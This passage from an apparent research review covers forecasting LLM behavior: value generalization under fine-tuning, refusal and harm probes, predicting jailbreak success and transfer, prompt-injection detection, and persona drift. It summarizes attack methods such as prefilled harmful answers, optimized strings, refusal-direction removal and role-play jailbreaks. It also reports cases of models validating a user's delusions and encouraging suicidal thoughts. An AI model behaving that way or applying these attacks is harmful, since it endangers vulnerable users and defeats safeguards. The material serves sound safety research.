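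The ceiling is below 1 because cosine similarity is symmetric, while the effects of training need not be. Training for honesty might reduce flattery more than training against flattery increases honesty, but a symmetric forecast has to give both the same number. Liu and colleagues estimated the ceiling at 0.89 by comparing the matrix with a symmetrized copy of itself. The copy contains the same measurement noise as the original, so this estimate does not account for chance variation between training runs. Andy Liu's *may research note* describes a smaller pilot study, with nine values, that examined this variation. Repeating the whole procedure on different random splits of the data gave a correlation of about 0.8, while persona vectors reached 0.32.

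### What a correlation of 0.45 can support

If the similarities and the effects both follow roughly normal distributions, a forecast with a rank correlation of 0.45 orders two randomly chosen pairs of values correctly about 66% of the time. Behavior embeddings, at 0.35, do so 62% of the time, and guessing does so 50% of the time. A developer could reasonably use such a forecast to decide which side effects to test first, but it would be a poor reason to skip a test, because many large effects will occur in pairs with unremarkable similarity.

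The correlation depends only on the order of the effects, so it would be the same if every effect in the matrix were positive but ranked in the same order. To predict whether honesty training will weaken another value, a developer needs earlier training runs that show the similarity level at which effects turn negative. The experiments also train one value at a time, while real training teaches many at once.

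Fine-tuning results from another model, where available, are a much better predictor. The matrices of different models trained by the same method correlate at 0.87 to 0.94, so the results for Olmo-3-7B predict how a value will spread in Qwen-3-30B about twice as well as measurements of Qwen's activations do. Results from the other training method correlate less strongly, at 0.58 to 0.69, but still predict better than the vectors. Some of the agreement may come from the shared setup, since all four models trained on the same data and faced the same scenarios. A single model, Qwen-3.6-27B, also wrote the supervised training answers and the scenarios, labelled the preference pairs and judged the replies.

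Persona vectors are useful for forecasting the effects of training a value that nobody has trained before, because there are no earlier runs to use. But the similarities between the vectors are nearly the same in every model, with an average correlation of 0.84. They can therefore forecast what models have in common, but do little to explain why one model reacts unusually.

### Sets of values and unlabelled data

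Liu and colleagues also used the vectors to forecast how firmly a model would hold to a set of values. They trained Qwen-3-8B separately on each of 64 sets of six values and measured a set's coherence as the average cosine similarity between its values' vectors. To test each trained model, they inserted a reply that violated its trained values into the conversation, as if the model had written it, followed by a user's "Tell me more." Models trained on more coherent sets returned to their values more often, with a correlation of 0.43. When coherence was computed from the definitions instead, the correlation was 0.12, which is indistinguishable from zero.

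However, the design favored persona vectors. The researchers picked the 64 sets so that coherence measured with persona vectors would vary widely, but did not do the same for the definitions. They also excluded behavior embeddings from this comparison, although these had been the strongest text-only rival.

All of these forecasts require the developer to say which values the training will teach, but real training data is seldom labeled with them. Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026), in *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, start from the dataset instead. For supervised fine-tuning, they compare activations in the same way as the projection difference. For preference data, they subtract the activations of the rejected answer from those of the preferred one. They average the result over the dataset and project it onto vectors for 265 values. This lets them rank the values by how much each should gain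 or lose, and they check the ranking against the model's answers to 43,960 test questions before and after training.

Most of the forecasts were better than chance. Activations gave better forecasts than text embeddings for preference training but worse ones for supervised fine-tuning. In one case, fine-tuning on buggy code lowered some safety-related values, and only the activations helped predict this, with a moderate correlation. The embeddings missed it because they captured only harmless programming requests. Similarly, reading the text did not reveal the hidden preferences for pandas and Reagan.

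Sun and colleagues point out a confounder that could make such forecasts look better than they are. In the test they used, the ideal answer for many values is a refusal, so when training makes a model refuse more often, all these values rise together. A forecaster who predicts that one change gets credit for dozens of values. Sun and colleagues rewrote the test to remove refusals, but the values still tended to move together along a broad line from safe to unsafe, and they call their results "somewhat inconclusive." Liu and colleagues' list also contains several values that favor caution and several that favor frank help with risky requests, so a single axis of caution might explain part of their 0.45.

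### Forecasting from outputs alone

Another way to forecast the spread is to extrapolate from the trained model's behavior, without using its activations. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on answers that show one bad trait in one subject. Some models trained on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and others on sycophantic answers to legal or medical questions. The researchers varied the learning rate over six orders of magnitude, so that some models barely changed and others learned the trait thoroughly. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, they also varied the amount of data and the length of training. They then measured how often each model showed the trait in the training subject and in others, such as cooking and cybersecurity.

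Percentages are awkward to fit with a straight line because they can't go below 0 or above 100. The researchers therefore apply the probit transform, which replaces a rate p with the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the area to its left. They write this Φ⁻¹(p). A rate of 50% becomes 0, a rate of 84.1% becomes 1, and a rate of 15.9% becomes −1. The transform stretches the two ends of the scale. Going from 1% to 2% covers 0.27 units, while going from 50% to 51% covers only 0.025. On this scale, the relationship is a line:

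Φ⁻¹(rate outside the training subject) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate inside it)

The slope β shows how fast the trait spreads as the model learns it. Suppose that earlier models gave α = −0.5 and β = 0.8 for some pair of subjects. The line then predicts:

| Rate inside | Probit | Predicted probit outside | Predicted rate outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | −2 | −2.1 | 1.8% |
| 15.9% | −1 | −1.3 | 9.7% |
| 50.0% | 0 | −0.5 | 30.9% |
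| 84.1% | 1 | 0.3 | 61.8% |

With all five models pooled, the fitted lines had an R² of at least 0.9 for each of 14 pairs of subjects, and 0.97 for unsafe medical advice spreading to do-it-yourself advice. Falcon Mamba fell near the same lines despite having a different architecture from the other four models. But R² was computed on the same points used to fit the lines, and those points range from almost no learning to almost complete learning. Over so wide a range, even a fairly loose relationship produces a high R².

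The researchers therefore also fitted each line on four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. The unsafe advice result is more informative, because sycophancy spread so completely that its rates inside and outside the training subject were about equal, and a forecaster could have assumed equal rates without fitting anything. In the published examples, the sycophancy questions also share a format in which the user gives a name and states a mistaken belief, so questions on a new subject may still have resembled the training questions.

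Unsafe advice spread less regularly. As models learned to give worse advice about extreme sports, their medical advice also got worse, with slopes between 0.39 and 0.66 in four models but only 0.16 in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. A line fitted to the other four would overestimate how quickly OLMo's medical advice deteriorates. This exception can't be predicted from the other models' rates, and it is the kind that an internal measurement would need to detect.

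The line also has a narrower use than the vectors. It requires the trained model's rate inside the training subject, so it cannot forecast a run that has not happened. It also requires results from earlier models on the outside subject, so it cannot forecast behavior in a setting that nobody has measured. It would have helped the developer of the fish-recipe model only if someone had asked earlier models about boats. Within those limits, it is a demanding baseline. Mukherjee and colleagues did not compare it with an activation-based forecast, but any measurement taken after fine-tuning would have to predict better than this line to justify the extra work.

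### When the line changes

Learning rate, training time and weight decay (a penalty that keeps the weights small) mostly moved models along the same line. They changed how strongly a model learned the unsafe behavior, and the spread changed with it. Even the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning changed the slopes by no more than 0.13 in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In Drake and Eberstadt's study, by contrast, the same choice decided whether training on insecure code drew on the misaligned persona. Both results may be right, because Drake and Eberstadt looked at the direction in which activations moved, while Mukherjee and colleagues counted unsafe answers. If so, the direction of the activations is an unreliable guide to how far the behavior spreads.

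The slope did change when the researchers trained only three consecutive layers and froze the rest. For unsafe medical advice spreading to do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. If a model gives unsafe do-it-yourself advice 10% of the time and its rate of unsafe medical advice rises from 50% to 84%, the do-it-yourself rate would rise to about 26% with a slope of 0.63 and about 18% with a slope of 0.37.

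Training the last layers gave a lower slope than training the first layers for all ten pairs of subjects in the unsafe-advice experiments, and in 48 of the 50 comparisons within individual models. Training the first layers could spread the behavior faster than training the whole network. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the slope from medical to sports advice was 1.15 for the first three layers, 0.82 for the whole model and 0.69 for the last three. Sycophancy spread at about the same rate whichever layers were trained.

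A projection difference or a signature would not reflect this choice, just as neither reflects the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Steering doesn't reveal its effect either. Mukherjee and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a vector for unsafe advice, one layer at a time. Steering the middle layers produced the most unsafe answers, and the slopes showed no consistent trend with depth. A researcher who picks the layer where steering works best, as is usual for persona vectors, therefore learns little about how the location of training will affect the spread.

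### When the same training has the opposite effect

Both studies found their regularities in models that had finished pretraining. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, instead used checkpoints (copies of a model saved during pretraining) from the OLMo 3 family. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same insecure code and measured how much this changed the probability that the model would choose a misaligned answer. The effect repeatedly changed sign as pretraining went on, so the same fine-tuning made some checkpoints clearly more misaligned and others slightly safer.

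Other tests in the paper show how abrupt such reversals can be. In one, the prompt contains solved arithmetic problems with the answers 1, 2, 3, followed by a problem whose answer isn't 4, so a model can either continue the pattern or do the sum. OLMo3-32B got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while its accuracy on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady. Random variation and optimizer instability are unlikely explanations, because the results are averages over four random seeds and hardly changed after one further step of pretraining. The researchers suggest that general and shallow ways of solving a task compete for limited capacity inside the model, and that recent training data may determine which one the model uses. For the fine-tuning results, they conjecture that the representations on which broad misalignment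 depends break down and recover.

This limits every method in this section that treats a model as interchangeable with its relatives. A forecast based only on the insecure code is the same for every checkpoint, and reusing another checkpoint's result fails too. Persona vectors may not help either if they change too little between checkpoints. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors built very early in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B still steered the finished assistant, so a trait's direction can persist while the effect of fine-tuning reverses.

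An internal measurement that identified which checkpoints insecure code makes worse would provide information that reading the training data cannot. It would still have to compete with simple behavioral tests of those checkpoints. Wen and colleagues used their prompting tests to choose one checkpoint that usually did well and one that usually did badly, then gave both the same training as assistants, including some safety examples. They attacked each model by writing the opening of a harmful answer for it to continue. The checkpoint that had done well withstood 53% of these attacks, and the other withstood 21%. The prompting tests, which used only outputs, had ranked the two correctly before the training began, though two checkpoints are thin evidence.

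## Probes read before the first word: predicting refusal and jailbreak success

The most studied safety question in predicting a trained model's individual answers is whether it will refuse a request or comply. Researchers try to predict this from the model's activations on the prompt, before it has written anything. Jailbreaks are the hard case because people design them to turn a refusal into compliance.

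### Why the end of the prompt matters

A model computes its first word from the activation at the last token of the prompt, which can carry information from the whole request. Refusals also tend to open with stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", and a model that has written "Sorry" usually goes on to refuse. Refusal is therefore easier to predict than most other behavior, because it depends largely on the first word.

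The last few tokens of a prompt usually come from a fixed template that developers wrap around the user's message, and they mark where the assistant's answer begins. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed these closing tokens and sent plainly harmful requests to three open models. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama2-chat-7B, from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2-7B and from 96% to 58.9% in Llama3-8B. The models seem to make part of the decision to refuse while processing the closing tokens, which contain no information about the request.

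Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, found a similar pattern on a question-answering dataset. They trained probes at every token of the question to predict the answer the model would give after writing out its reasoning. Probes on the first quarter of the question did little better than chance, and accuracy jumped at the final tokens.

A probe that reads only the prompt makes its prediction before the model starts writing, though the prediction can be wrong. Probes that run while the model writes can raise an alarm too late. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) shows this for answers that collapse into repetitive loops. On a Mistral model, the probes flagged 99% of these answers, but fewer than half of their alarms came before the loop began. On an Apertus and a Llama model, most alarms came before the loop.

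### Training a probe on what the model did

Researchers label the training prompts for such a probe by how the model responds to them. They save the activation at the last prompt token, let the model answer, and have a judge mark the answer as a refusal or as compliance. The same prompt can therefore have different labels for different models.

Ashok and May allowed their probes to abstain. Using a separate set of labelled prompts, they looked for the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 90% of a probe's predictions were right, then accepted only predictions above that threshold. In two datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions, the probes made predictions for about 15% of the questions in one and 44% in the other. In a dataset of malicious and benign requests, they made predictions for 83%. More than 90% of these predictions matched what the model did.

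The 83% is less impressive than it looks because the researchers had told the model to refuse malicious requests, so a probe that only detected malice would have predicted the refusals as well.

Agreement also fell below the 90% threshold, to as low as 84%, when the probes predicted whether the model would produce a correctly formatted data file. Ashok and May let confident probes replace the model's written reasoning on classification tasks. On familiar datasets, this reduced computation by 65% on average, with no average loss of accuracy. When they trained the probes on other datasets, it reduced computation by 81% and accuracy by 2.3% on average. The two sets of averages cover different tasks, but a well-calibrated probe should abstain more often on unfamiliar material, and these probes seem to have abstained less.

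### Recognizing harm and predicting refusal

A successful jailbreak is a harmful request that the model answers, so an accurate measure of harm must be high for that prompt, while an accurate forecast of refusal must be low.

Zhao and colleagues looked for the two signals in different places. At the last token of the user's text, they averaged the activations of harmful requests and, separately, of harmless ones. At the last token of the whole prompt, they averaged those of refused and of accepted requests. A new prompt gets a score at each place according to which average it resembles more:

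Δ = average over all layers of [cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₀)]

Here h is the prompt's activation, cos is cosine similarity, μ₁ is the average activation for harmful (or refused) prompts, and μ₀ is the average for harmless (or accepted) ones. Suppose a jailbreak's activation at the end of the user's text has a similarity of 0.8 to the harmful average and 0.5 to the harmless one. Its harm score is 0.3, so the model represents the request as harmful. If the activation at the end of the prompt has a similarity of 0.4 to the refused average and 0.7 to the accepted one, the refusal score is −0.3, which predicts that the model will comply anyway.

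To see what each place encodes, the researchers used requests on which the models had made mistakes.

| Request | End of the user's text | End of the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model complied | Resembles harmful requests | Resembles accepted requests |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Resembles harmless requests | Resembles refused requests |

The score at the end of the prompt tracked the model's behavior even when that behavior was a mistake. But these results are averages over groups of prompts, so they don't show how often the score would be right about a single prompt.

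The difference between the two averages at each place gives a direction. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Steering along either one could make the model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone were not enough to distinguish them. The researchers therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

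Jailbreaks that used optimized strings of nonsense text or elaborate prompt templates generally lowered the refusal score, but the harm score sometimes stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes made a harmful request score as harmless.

The harm score is a good filter for harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify requests from their text. The score was more accurate in 11 of 15 comparisons across three models and tied in one. It flagged 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had accepted, while Llama Guard flagged 45.5%. But if used to forecast refusals, the score would have been wrong on all the requests it flagged in that set, because Llama 2 had complied with them.

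Fine-tuning widens the gap between the internal scores and the model's behavior. After the researchers trained the models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the models began to accept new harmful requests, yet the harm score hardly changed. They report similar results for the refusal score. If that holds, a refusal forecast built before fine-tuning could keep predicting refusal for requests the model now accepts.

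*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) supports the separation in other models. It reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the two signals in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. It also compares four models and finds that refusal depends on perceived harm in two of them and on moral content more broadly in a third, while the result for the fourth is unclear. A harm probe could therefore forecast refusal well in one model and poorly in another.

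*HARC* (2026) finds that the harm and refusal directions are close together in the middle layers and diverge in the late layers of models from five families. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds them nearly perpendicular at every layer of a multilingual model, with a similarity of at most 0.10. The second study compares the harm direction with the change in activations that accompanies an actual refusal, which may explain part of the disagreement. Either way, a probe on a middle layer risks detecting harm instead of refusal.

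A model can also recognize harm before it is trained to refuse. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) shows that a probe can separate harmful from harmless prompts in base models, while their instruction-trained versions show a much stronger push toward refusal words. A probe that separates the two kinds of prompt perfectly may therefore be no help in predicting whether the model refuses.

### A forecast on a sensitive subject

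Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, tested a refusal direction on text unlike the data used to build it. They built the direction from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, excluding everything related to suicide or self-harm. They then ran six open models on social media posts in which people disclose suicidal thoughts, and projected the models' activations onto the direction. They used the middle layer of every model, so the results could not influence the choice of layer.

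They report that the direction predicted which disclosures the models would refuse to engage with. Removing it from the activations reduced the refusals, which suggests that the models treat some people in distress much like people asking for harmful help. Forecasters hope for this kind of transfer, where a measure developed on one subject predicts behavior on a new one.

Across the models, though, risky replies came mainly from inattention to what the person had disclosed, and only partly from refusal, the predicted behavior. When the researchers suppressed refusal, the models engaged more, but their replies were not reliably safer and were sometimes riskier. So a developer who can predict that a model will reply still can't tell whether the reply will be good.

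### Known attacks and new ones

Detecting an attack in a prompt is fairly easy. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) trains a classifier on activations and finds that jailbreak prompts separate from benign ones in early layers. The training and test jailbreaks come from the same public collection, so the paper does not test the classifier on new kinds of attack.

*BASIS* (2026) tests a probe on types of prompt injection it wasn't trained on. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will process. The probe predicts whether the text contains an injection, and a separate probe predicts whether the model will follow it. The researchers trained versions of the first probe on Qwen3-8B, each on a single type of injection, and tested them on all six. Every version ranked every injected text above every clean one.

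Predicting whether an attack will succeed is harder. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) was an early test. It combined 300 harmful requests with 35 types of attack to make 10,800 jailbreak attempts. The researchers ran these on five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and had an automatic judge decide which answers fulfilled the harmful request. The probes used only the activation at the last prompt token, averaged over the model's layers. The researchers compared a linear probe with two kinds that can learn curved boundaries between success and failure.

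When trained and tested on the same types of attack, the probes were over 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. Guessing would be 50% accurate, because the researchers balanced the data to include equal numbers of successful and failed attempts.

They then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful types of attack and tested them on the tenth, repeating this for each type. Accuracy on the type left out was often below the guessing baseline. It averaged under 70% in most cases, and few probes exceeded 80%. All three kinds of probe did consistently better on the Mistral model than on the other four. Mistral was the only model without explicit safety fine-tuning, and the median attack succeeded 26% of the time on it, compared with 2% to 10% on the others.

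One explanation is that the probes learned which attacks work. Suppose half the attempts use an attack that succeeds 80% of the time and half use one that succeeds 20% of the time. A probe that recognizes only the attack and predicts its usual result is right 80% of the time, as is a person who reads the prompt and knows the two success rates. Neither has a basis for predicting the result of a third attack. If the new attack works but resembles a weak one, accuracy can fall below chance.

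Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. They add that their probes may have missed a universal feature, and their models are small by current standards.

Earlier work in 2024 had suggested the opposite. Andy Arditi and colleagues had shown that removing a single direction from a model's activations largely stops it from refusing. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery then built a vector for each of many attack types by taking the activation of a harmful request with the attack and subtracting the activation of the same request without it. They subtracted these vectors while four chat models processed attacks that had previously succeeded. Average success fell from 100% to below 14% for every vector, while a random vector of the same length left it at 57% to 71%. Most vectors also worked against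 other types of attack. Ball and colleagues suggested that different jailbreaks may work through a similar mechanism.

The two results are compatible because a vector that pushes the model back toward refusal can block many attacks without showing which of them would have succeeded. Ball and colleagues also tested whether an attack's success could be predicted from how far it lowers the model's perception of harm. Successful attacks usually lowered it, but the size of the drop had no clear relation to how often the attack worked.

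Kirch and colleagues found the same split between control and prediction in their own study. Nonlinear probes failed to predict whether unfamiliar attacks would succeed. But on 100 plain harmful requests, steering with probes of this kind had a larger effect on how often the models complied than steering with linear probes did. As a defense, nonlinear steering was at least as effective as a simple round of safety fine-tuning.

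The later results are stronger, but they concern different questions. The injection probe detects that an attack is present. Zhao and colleagues built their harm score from plain requests and it still detected many jailbreaks, but it measures harm. Goel and colleagues' direction carried over to posts on a new subject, but those posts weren't attempts to defeat a refusal.

### Asking the model to predict itself

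The simplest alternative to a probe is to ask the model whether it will refuse. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then sent the same request in a fresh conversation and compared the response with the prediction. The 300 requests covered ten sensitive topics and ranged from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Each also appeared in paraphrased form.

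The table shows how often the predictions were right. The middle columns cover requests that a model refused only some of the time.

| Model | All requests | Refused 0–20% of the time | Refused 20–40% | Refused 60–80% | Refused 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 98.8% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 96.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 93.8% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 96.4% | 66.0% | 69.1% | 95.8% |
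| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 68.7% | 55.6% | 66.7% | 98.9% |

Self-prediction needs no access to activations and can be very accurate. Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence rating for 85% of requests, and it was right on 98.3% of those. Confidence was less reliable for the other models. GPT-5.2 gave its highest rating to 80% of its wrong predictions, and Llama was right only 76.3% of the time when it was most confident.

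The overall scores are high in large part because many requests were easy to predict. The models refused only 0.3% of the borderline requests, which made up a third of the total, and 57% of the likely harmful ones, which made up a sixth. If they always answered the two safest groups and always refused the most harmful one, a forecaster who knew only each request's group would be right about 93% of the time. Sonnet 4's predictions were wrong on 9% of borderline requests, whereas predicting compliance every time would almost never have been wrong.

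Results also depend on how refusal is defined. Gondil counted partial refusals, in which a model declines one part of a request and helps with another. When he counted only full refusals, accuracy changed by 15 to 32 percentage points for the Claude and GPT models and by 0.3 points for Llama, which rarely gives partial answers. Anyone training a probe on refusal labels faces the same choice, and probes trained on different definitions predict different things.

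Gondil's models and requests differ from those in the probe studies, so the scores can't be compared directly. A fair test would ask an open model for its prediction and train a probe on the same prompts, including jailbreaks, which are largely absent from Gondil's set.

### Forecasting which attacks carry over to another model

A developer may care more about how well a new model resists thousands of prompts than about how it handles one. If attackers have already tested their prompts on an older model, those results may show which ones will work on the new model.

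In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran 10,329 attack prompts on each of 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They collected ten answers per prompt and had a judge score each answer from 0 (safe or useless) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). A prompt's strength is its average score, and a prompt counts as successful if at least one answer scores 0.5 or higher. A prompt with one answer scored 0.9 and nine scored 0 therefore counts as a success, even though its strength is only 0.09.

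They measured the similarity of two models with harmless prompts only. For each of 10,000 everyday instructions, they found the 100 other instructions whose activations lay closest to it in one model, and did the same in the other model. The similarity is the share of these neighbor pairs that the models have in common:

similarity = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

G and G′ are the two models' sets of neighbor pairs. For example, if a prompt's three nearest neighbors are A, B and C in one model and B, C and D in the other, the models share two of the four distinct neighbors, for a score of 0.5. The comparison works even when the two models' activations have different lengths, because it uses only which prompts are neighbors.

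For each pair of models, the researchers then measured how well a prompt's strength on one predicts its success on the other, using AUROC averaged over both directions. This AUROC rose with similarity. No highly similar pair had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. If a model is highly similar to one with known weaknesses, jailbreaks that work on that model may therefore also work on it, but low similarity doesn't rule this out.

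The relationship was much tighter among models of at least 14 billion parameters, which the researchers take as a sign that it strengthens with scale. But only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives 15 pairs, and three of the six are versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters. Models from one family share much of their training, so a forecaster who assumed that they also share weaknesses might have done nearly as well. The researchers also chose to take activations at 80% of each model's depth after seeing that this depth predicted transfer best.

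A further experiment makes it less likely that family resemblance is the whole explanation. The researchers fine-tuned each model on answers that a model from a different family gave to harmless requests, mixed with some of the first model's own refusals. This made the two models' activations more similar, and attacks then transferred more easily between them.

### Forecasting susceptibility from outputs alone

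Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, use models' answers instead of activations to predict how often a new model will give in to attacks. They collected answers to the same prompts from 79 models, including proprietary ones, and turned each answer into a vector with a text-embedding model. They measure the distance between two models by how similar their answers are on average, and use these distances to place all the models in an eight-dimensional space. They then predict a new model's attack success rate from the rates of models near it.

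The full test has 2,622 attack prompts. Helm and colleagues sent each new model only a few of them and combined the success rate on those few with the map's prediction. They repeated this over 200 random splits of the models, with 50 for fitting and 29 for testing. One task was to find the most susceptible quarter of models, scored by the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall, so guessing gives about 0.25. The combined method reached 0.84 with ten prompts and 0.94 with 50 prompts, about 2% of the full test.

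With five prompts, the map alone scored 0.67 and the observed success rate alone scored 0.59. Combining them brought the predicted success rate about 5 percentage points closer to the true rate than the observed rate alone did. With 50 prompts, the improvement was 0.3 points. The map helps most when a developer can run only a few tests, and it becomes almost redundant after a few dozen.

With five prompts, the combined method also beat a baseline that gives each model the average rate of other models from the same company. Angell and colleagues' similarity measure would need to beat this baseline too. Harmless prompts placed models on the map about as well as a typical category of harmful prompts did, so a developer could get a rough estimate without sending any attacks.

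The study's main judge counts an answer as a successful attack if it is at least ten characters long and contains none of 30 refusal phrases, so a vague or useless answer counts as a success. A language model judge gave lower success rates but ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.87. The study used only the last message of a longer conversation for each attack, so the results may differ for attacks that build up over many turns.

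Angell and colleagues' measure predicts which prompts are likely to carry over between two models, while the map gives one success rate for a whole model. The map is the stronger baseline for choosing which models need better defenses, because it works on models whose activations are private and needs about ten prompts.

Both forecasts depend on more than the model's weights. Helm and colleagues repeated their experiment on one model, Google's Gemma-3-4b-it, with 100 different system prompts, the instructions that a developer places before the conversation. The attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%. A similarity score computed once for the model would be the same for all 100 versions, so a forecaster would have to measure the activations again with each system prompt.

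## Simulated conversations: predicting persona drift

Like a system prompt, a long conversation can change a model's behavior, even when the user isn't attacking it. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who discussed AI consciousness with Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba. At first the model hedged. The user kept insisting that something more was going on, and later mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen answered that the user was not losing touch with reality but "touching the edges of something real."

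Lu and colleagues call such a change persona drift because the model gradually leaves the helpful assistant character that its developers trained into it. They built a direction to measure the drift and tested whether a model's position along it predicts harmful answers. They use the term only for departures from this default character, while other researchers use it when a model slowly drops a role that a prompt assigned. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, for example, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models play a student with ADHD and judged from the text how well each kept up the role over 28 turns.

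### How to build the Assistant Axis

The researchers used Google's Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, all open models. They listed 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and jester, and wrote five system prompts for each. Under each prompt, each model answered 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 answers per role. Each model also gave 1,200 answers as itself, with no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself."

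A second model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all. For every role with at least ten fully played answers, the researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of those answers, which gives one vector per role. Like a persona vector, the axis is a difference between averages:

v = (average activation of the default assistant) − (average of the role vectors)

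A high projection means the model's activations resemble those of the default assistant. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with the default assistant at (5, 2), a tutor at (4, 2), an angel at (1, 4) and a demon at (1, 0). The three roles average (2, 2), and subtracting that from the default assistant gives the axis (3, 0), so the projection is the first number. It is 5 for the default assistant, 4 for the tutor, and 1 for both the angel and the demon, because the second number, which separates those two, has no effect.

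The researchers also looked for the main directions along which the role vectors differ, without labeling any role as the default. In all three models, the strongest direction ran from fantastical characters like bards and ghosts to roles like evaluator and consultant. The default assistant lay at the consultant end, and the direction had a cosine similarity of more than 0.71 with the axis at the middle layer. This contrast therefore seems to be prominent in these models. Lu and colleagues also provide causal evidence, since steering toward the assistant end made role-play jailbreaks less successful.

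Together, all the directions found in the role vectors account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' activations on ordinary chat replies. The rest probably reflects subject matter and wording. *Many Are My Names*, a 2026 study of assistant and role-play personas, uses a similar direction only as a measuring scale and does not claim that it is the one true direction for the assistant.

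### Which conversations cause drift

To observe drift, Lu and colleagues had another language model play the user in four domains: coding help, writing help, therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Each domain had five invented users with 20 topics each, which made 100 conversations per domain of up to 15 turns. The tested model had no system prompt. The researchers repeated the experiment with three models as the user (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) so that the results would not depend on any one of them. People also checked that the transcripts read naturally.

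At each turn, the activations of the model's replies were averaged over all conversations in a domain, and the average was projected onto the axis. In coding and writing conversations, the projection fell slightly but stayed in the assistant's usual range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, it fell much further. The pattern appeared in all three models with all three simulated users.

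The trajectories are averages, so they don't show how many individual conversations drifted. A moderate average decline could come from every conversation drifting moderately or from a few drifting a long way. The simulated users may also have pressed their subjects more persistently than real people do, and Lu and colleagues recommend repeating the study with human users.

### Forecasting harm one turn ahead

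The researchers then tested whether a model far from the assistant end is more likely to answer harmful questions. They combined the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to create 2,750 opening turns and recorded the projection of the model's reply to each. They followed every opening with each of 440 harmful questions, such as a request for strategies for a successful ransomware attack, in separate conversations. This gave 1.21 million second turns per model. The harm rate of an opening is the share of its 440 continuations in which the model gave a harmful answer.

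The correlation between first-turn projection and second-turn harm rate ranged from 0.39 to 0.52, so a linear fit on the projection explains about 15% to 27% of the variance in harm rate across openings.

Some of this remainder comes from differences between roles such as the angel and the demon, which are about equally far from the assistant, though the demon gives harmful answers more often. Suppose half of all openings stay close to the assistant and never lead to harm. The other half are far away, split equally between angels, which also never lead to harm, and demons, which do so 60% of the time. The best forecast from distance alone is 30% for every distant opening, which is 30 points too high for angels and 30 points too low for demons. Distance would explain a third of the variance in this invented case, slightly more than Lu and colleagues found.

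Openings near the assistant end of the axis very rarely led to harmful answers, so a high projection is fairly reassuring. A low projection is less informative, because harmful answers may or may not follow. An operator could use the axis to decide which conversations to examine more closely, but would then need another measure to distinguish harmful personas, such as demons, from harmless ones, such as angels.

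The experiment also differs from natural drift. The models left the assistant's range because a system prompt told them to play a role, and the test used the same roles that had defined the axis. Lu and colleagues do offer case studies of conversations that drift by themselves, in which the projection falls as the replies get worse. In one, Llama 3.3 70B encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. But they computed each projection from the harmful reply itself, so these cases show detection rather than prediction.

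### What the latest message already reveals

Lu and colleagues also asked which user messages move a model along the axis. They converted 15,000 messages from the simulated conversations into vectors with a small text-embedding model, then fitted a linear regression to predict the projection of the model's next reply onto the axis. The R² was between 0.53 and 0.77. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the model near the assistant end. Messages that disclosed emotional distress, demanded that the model describe its inner experience or asked for writing in a particular voice moved it away.

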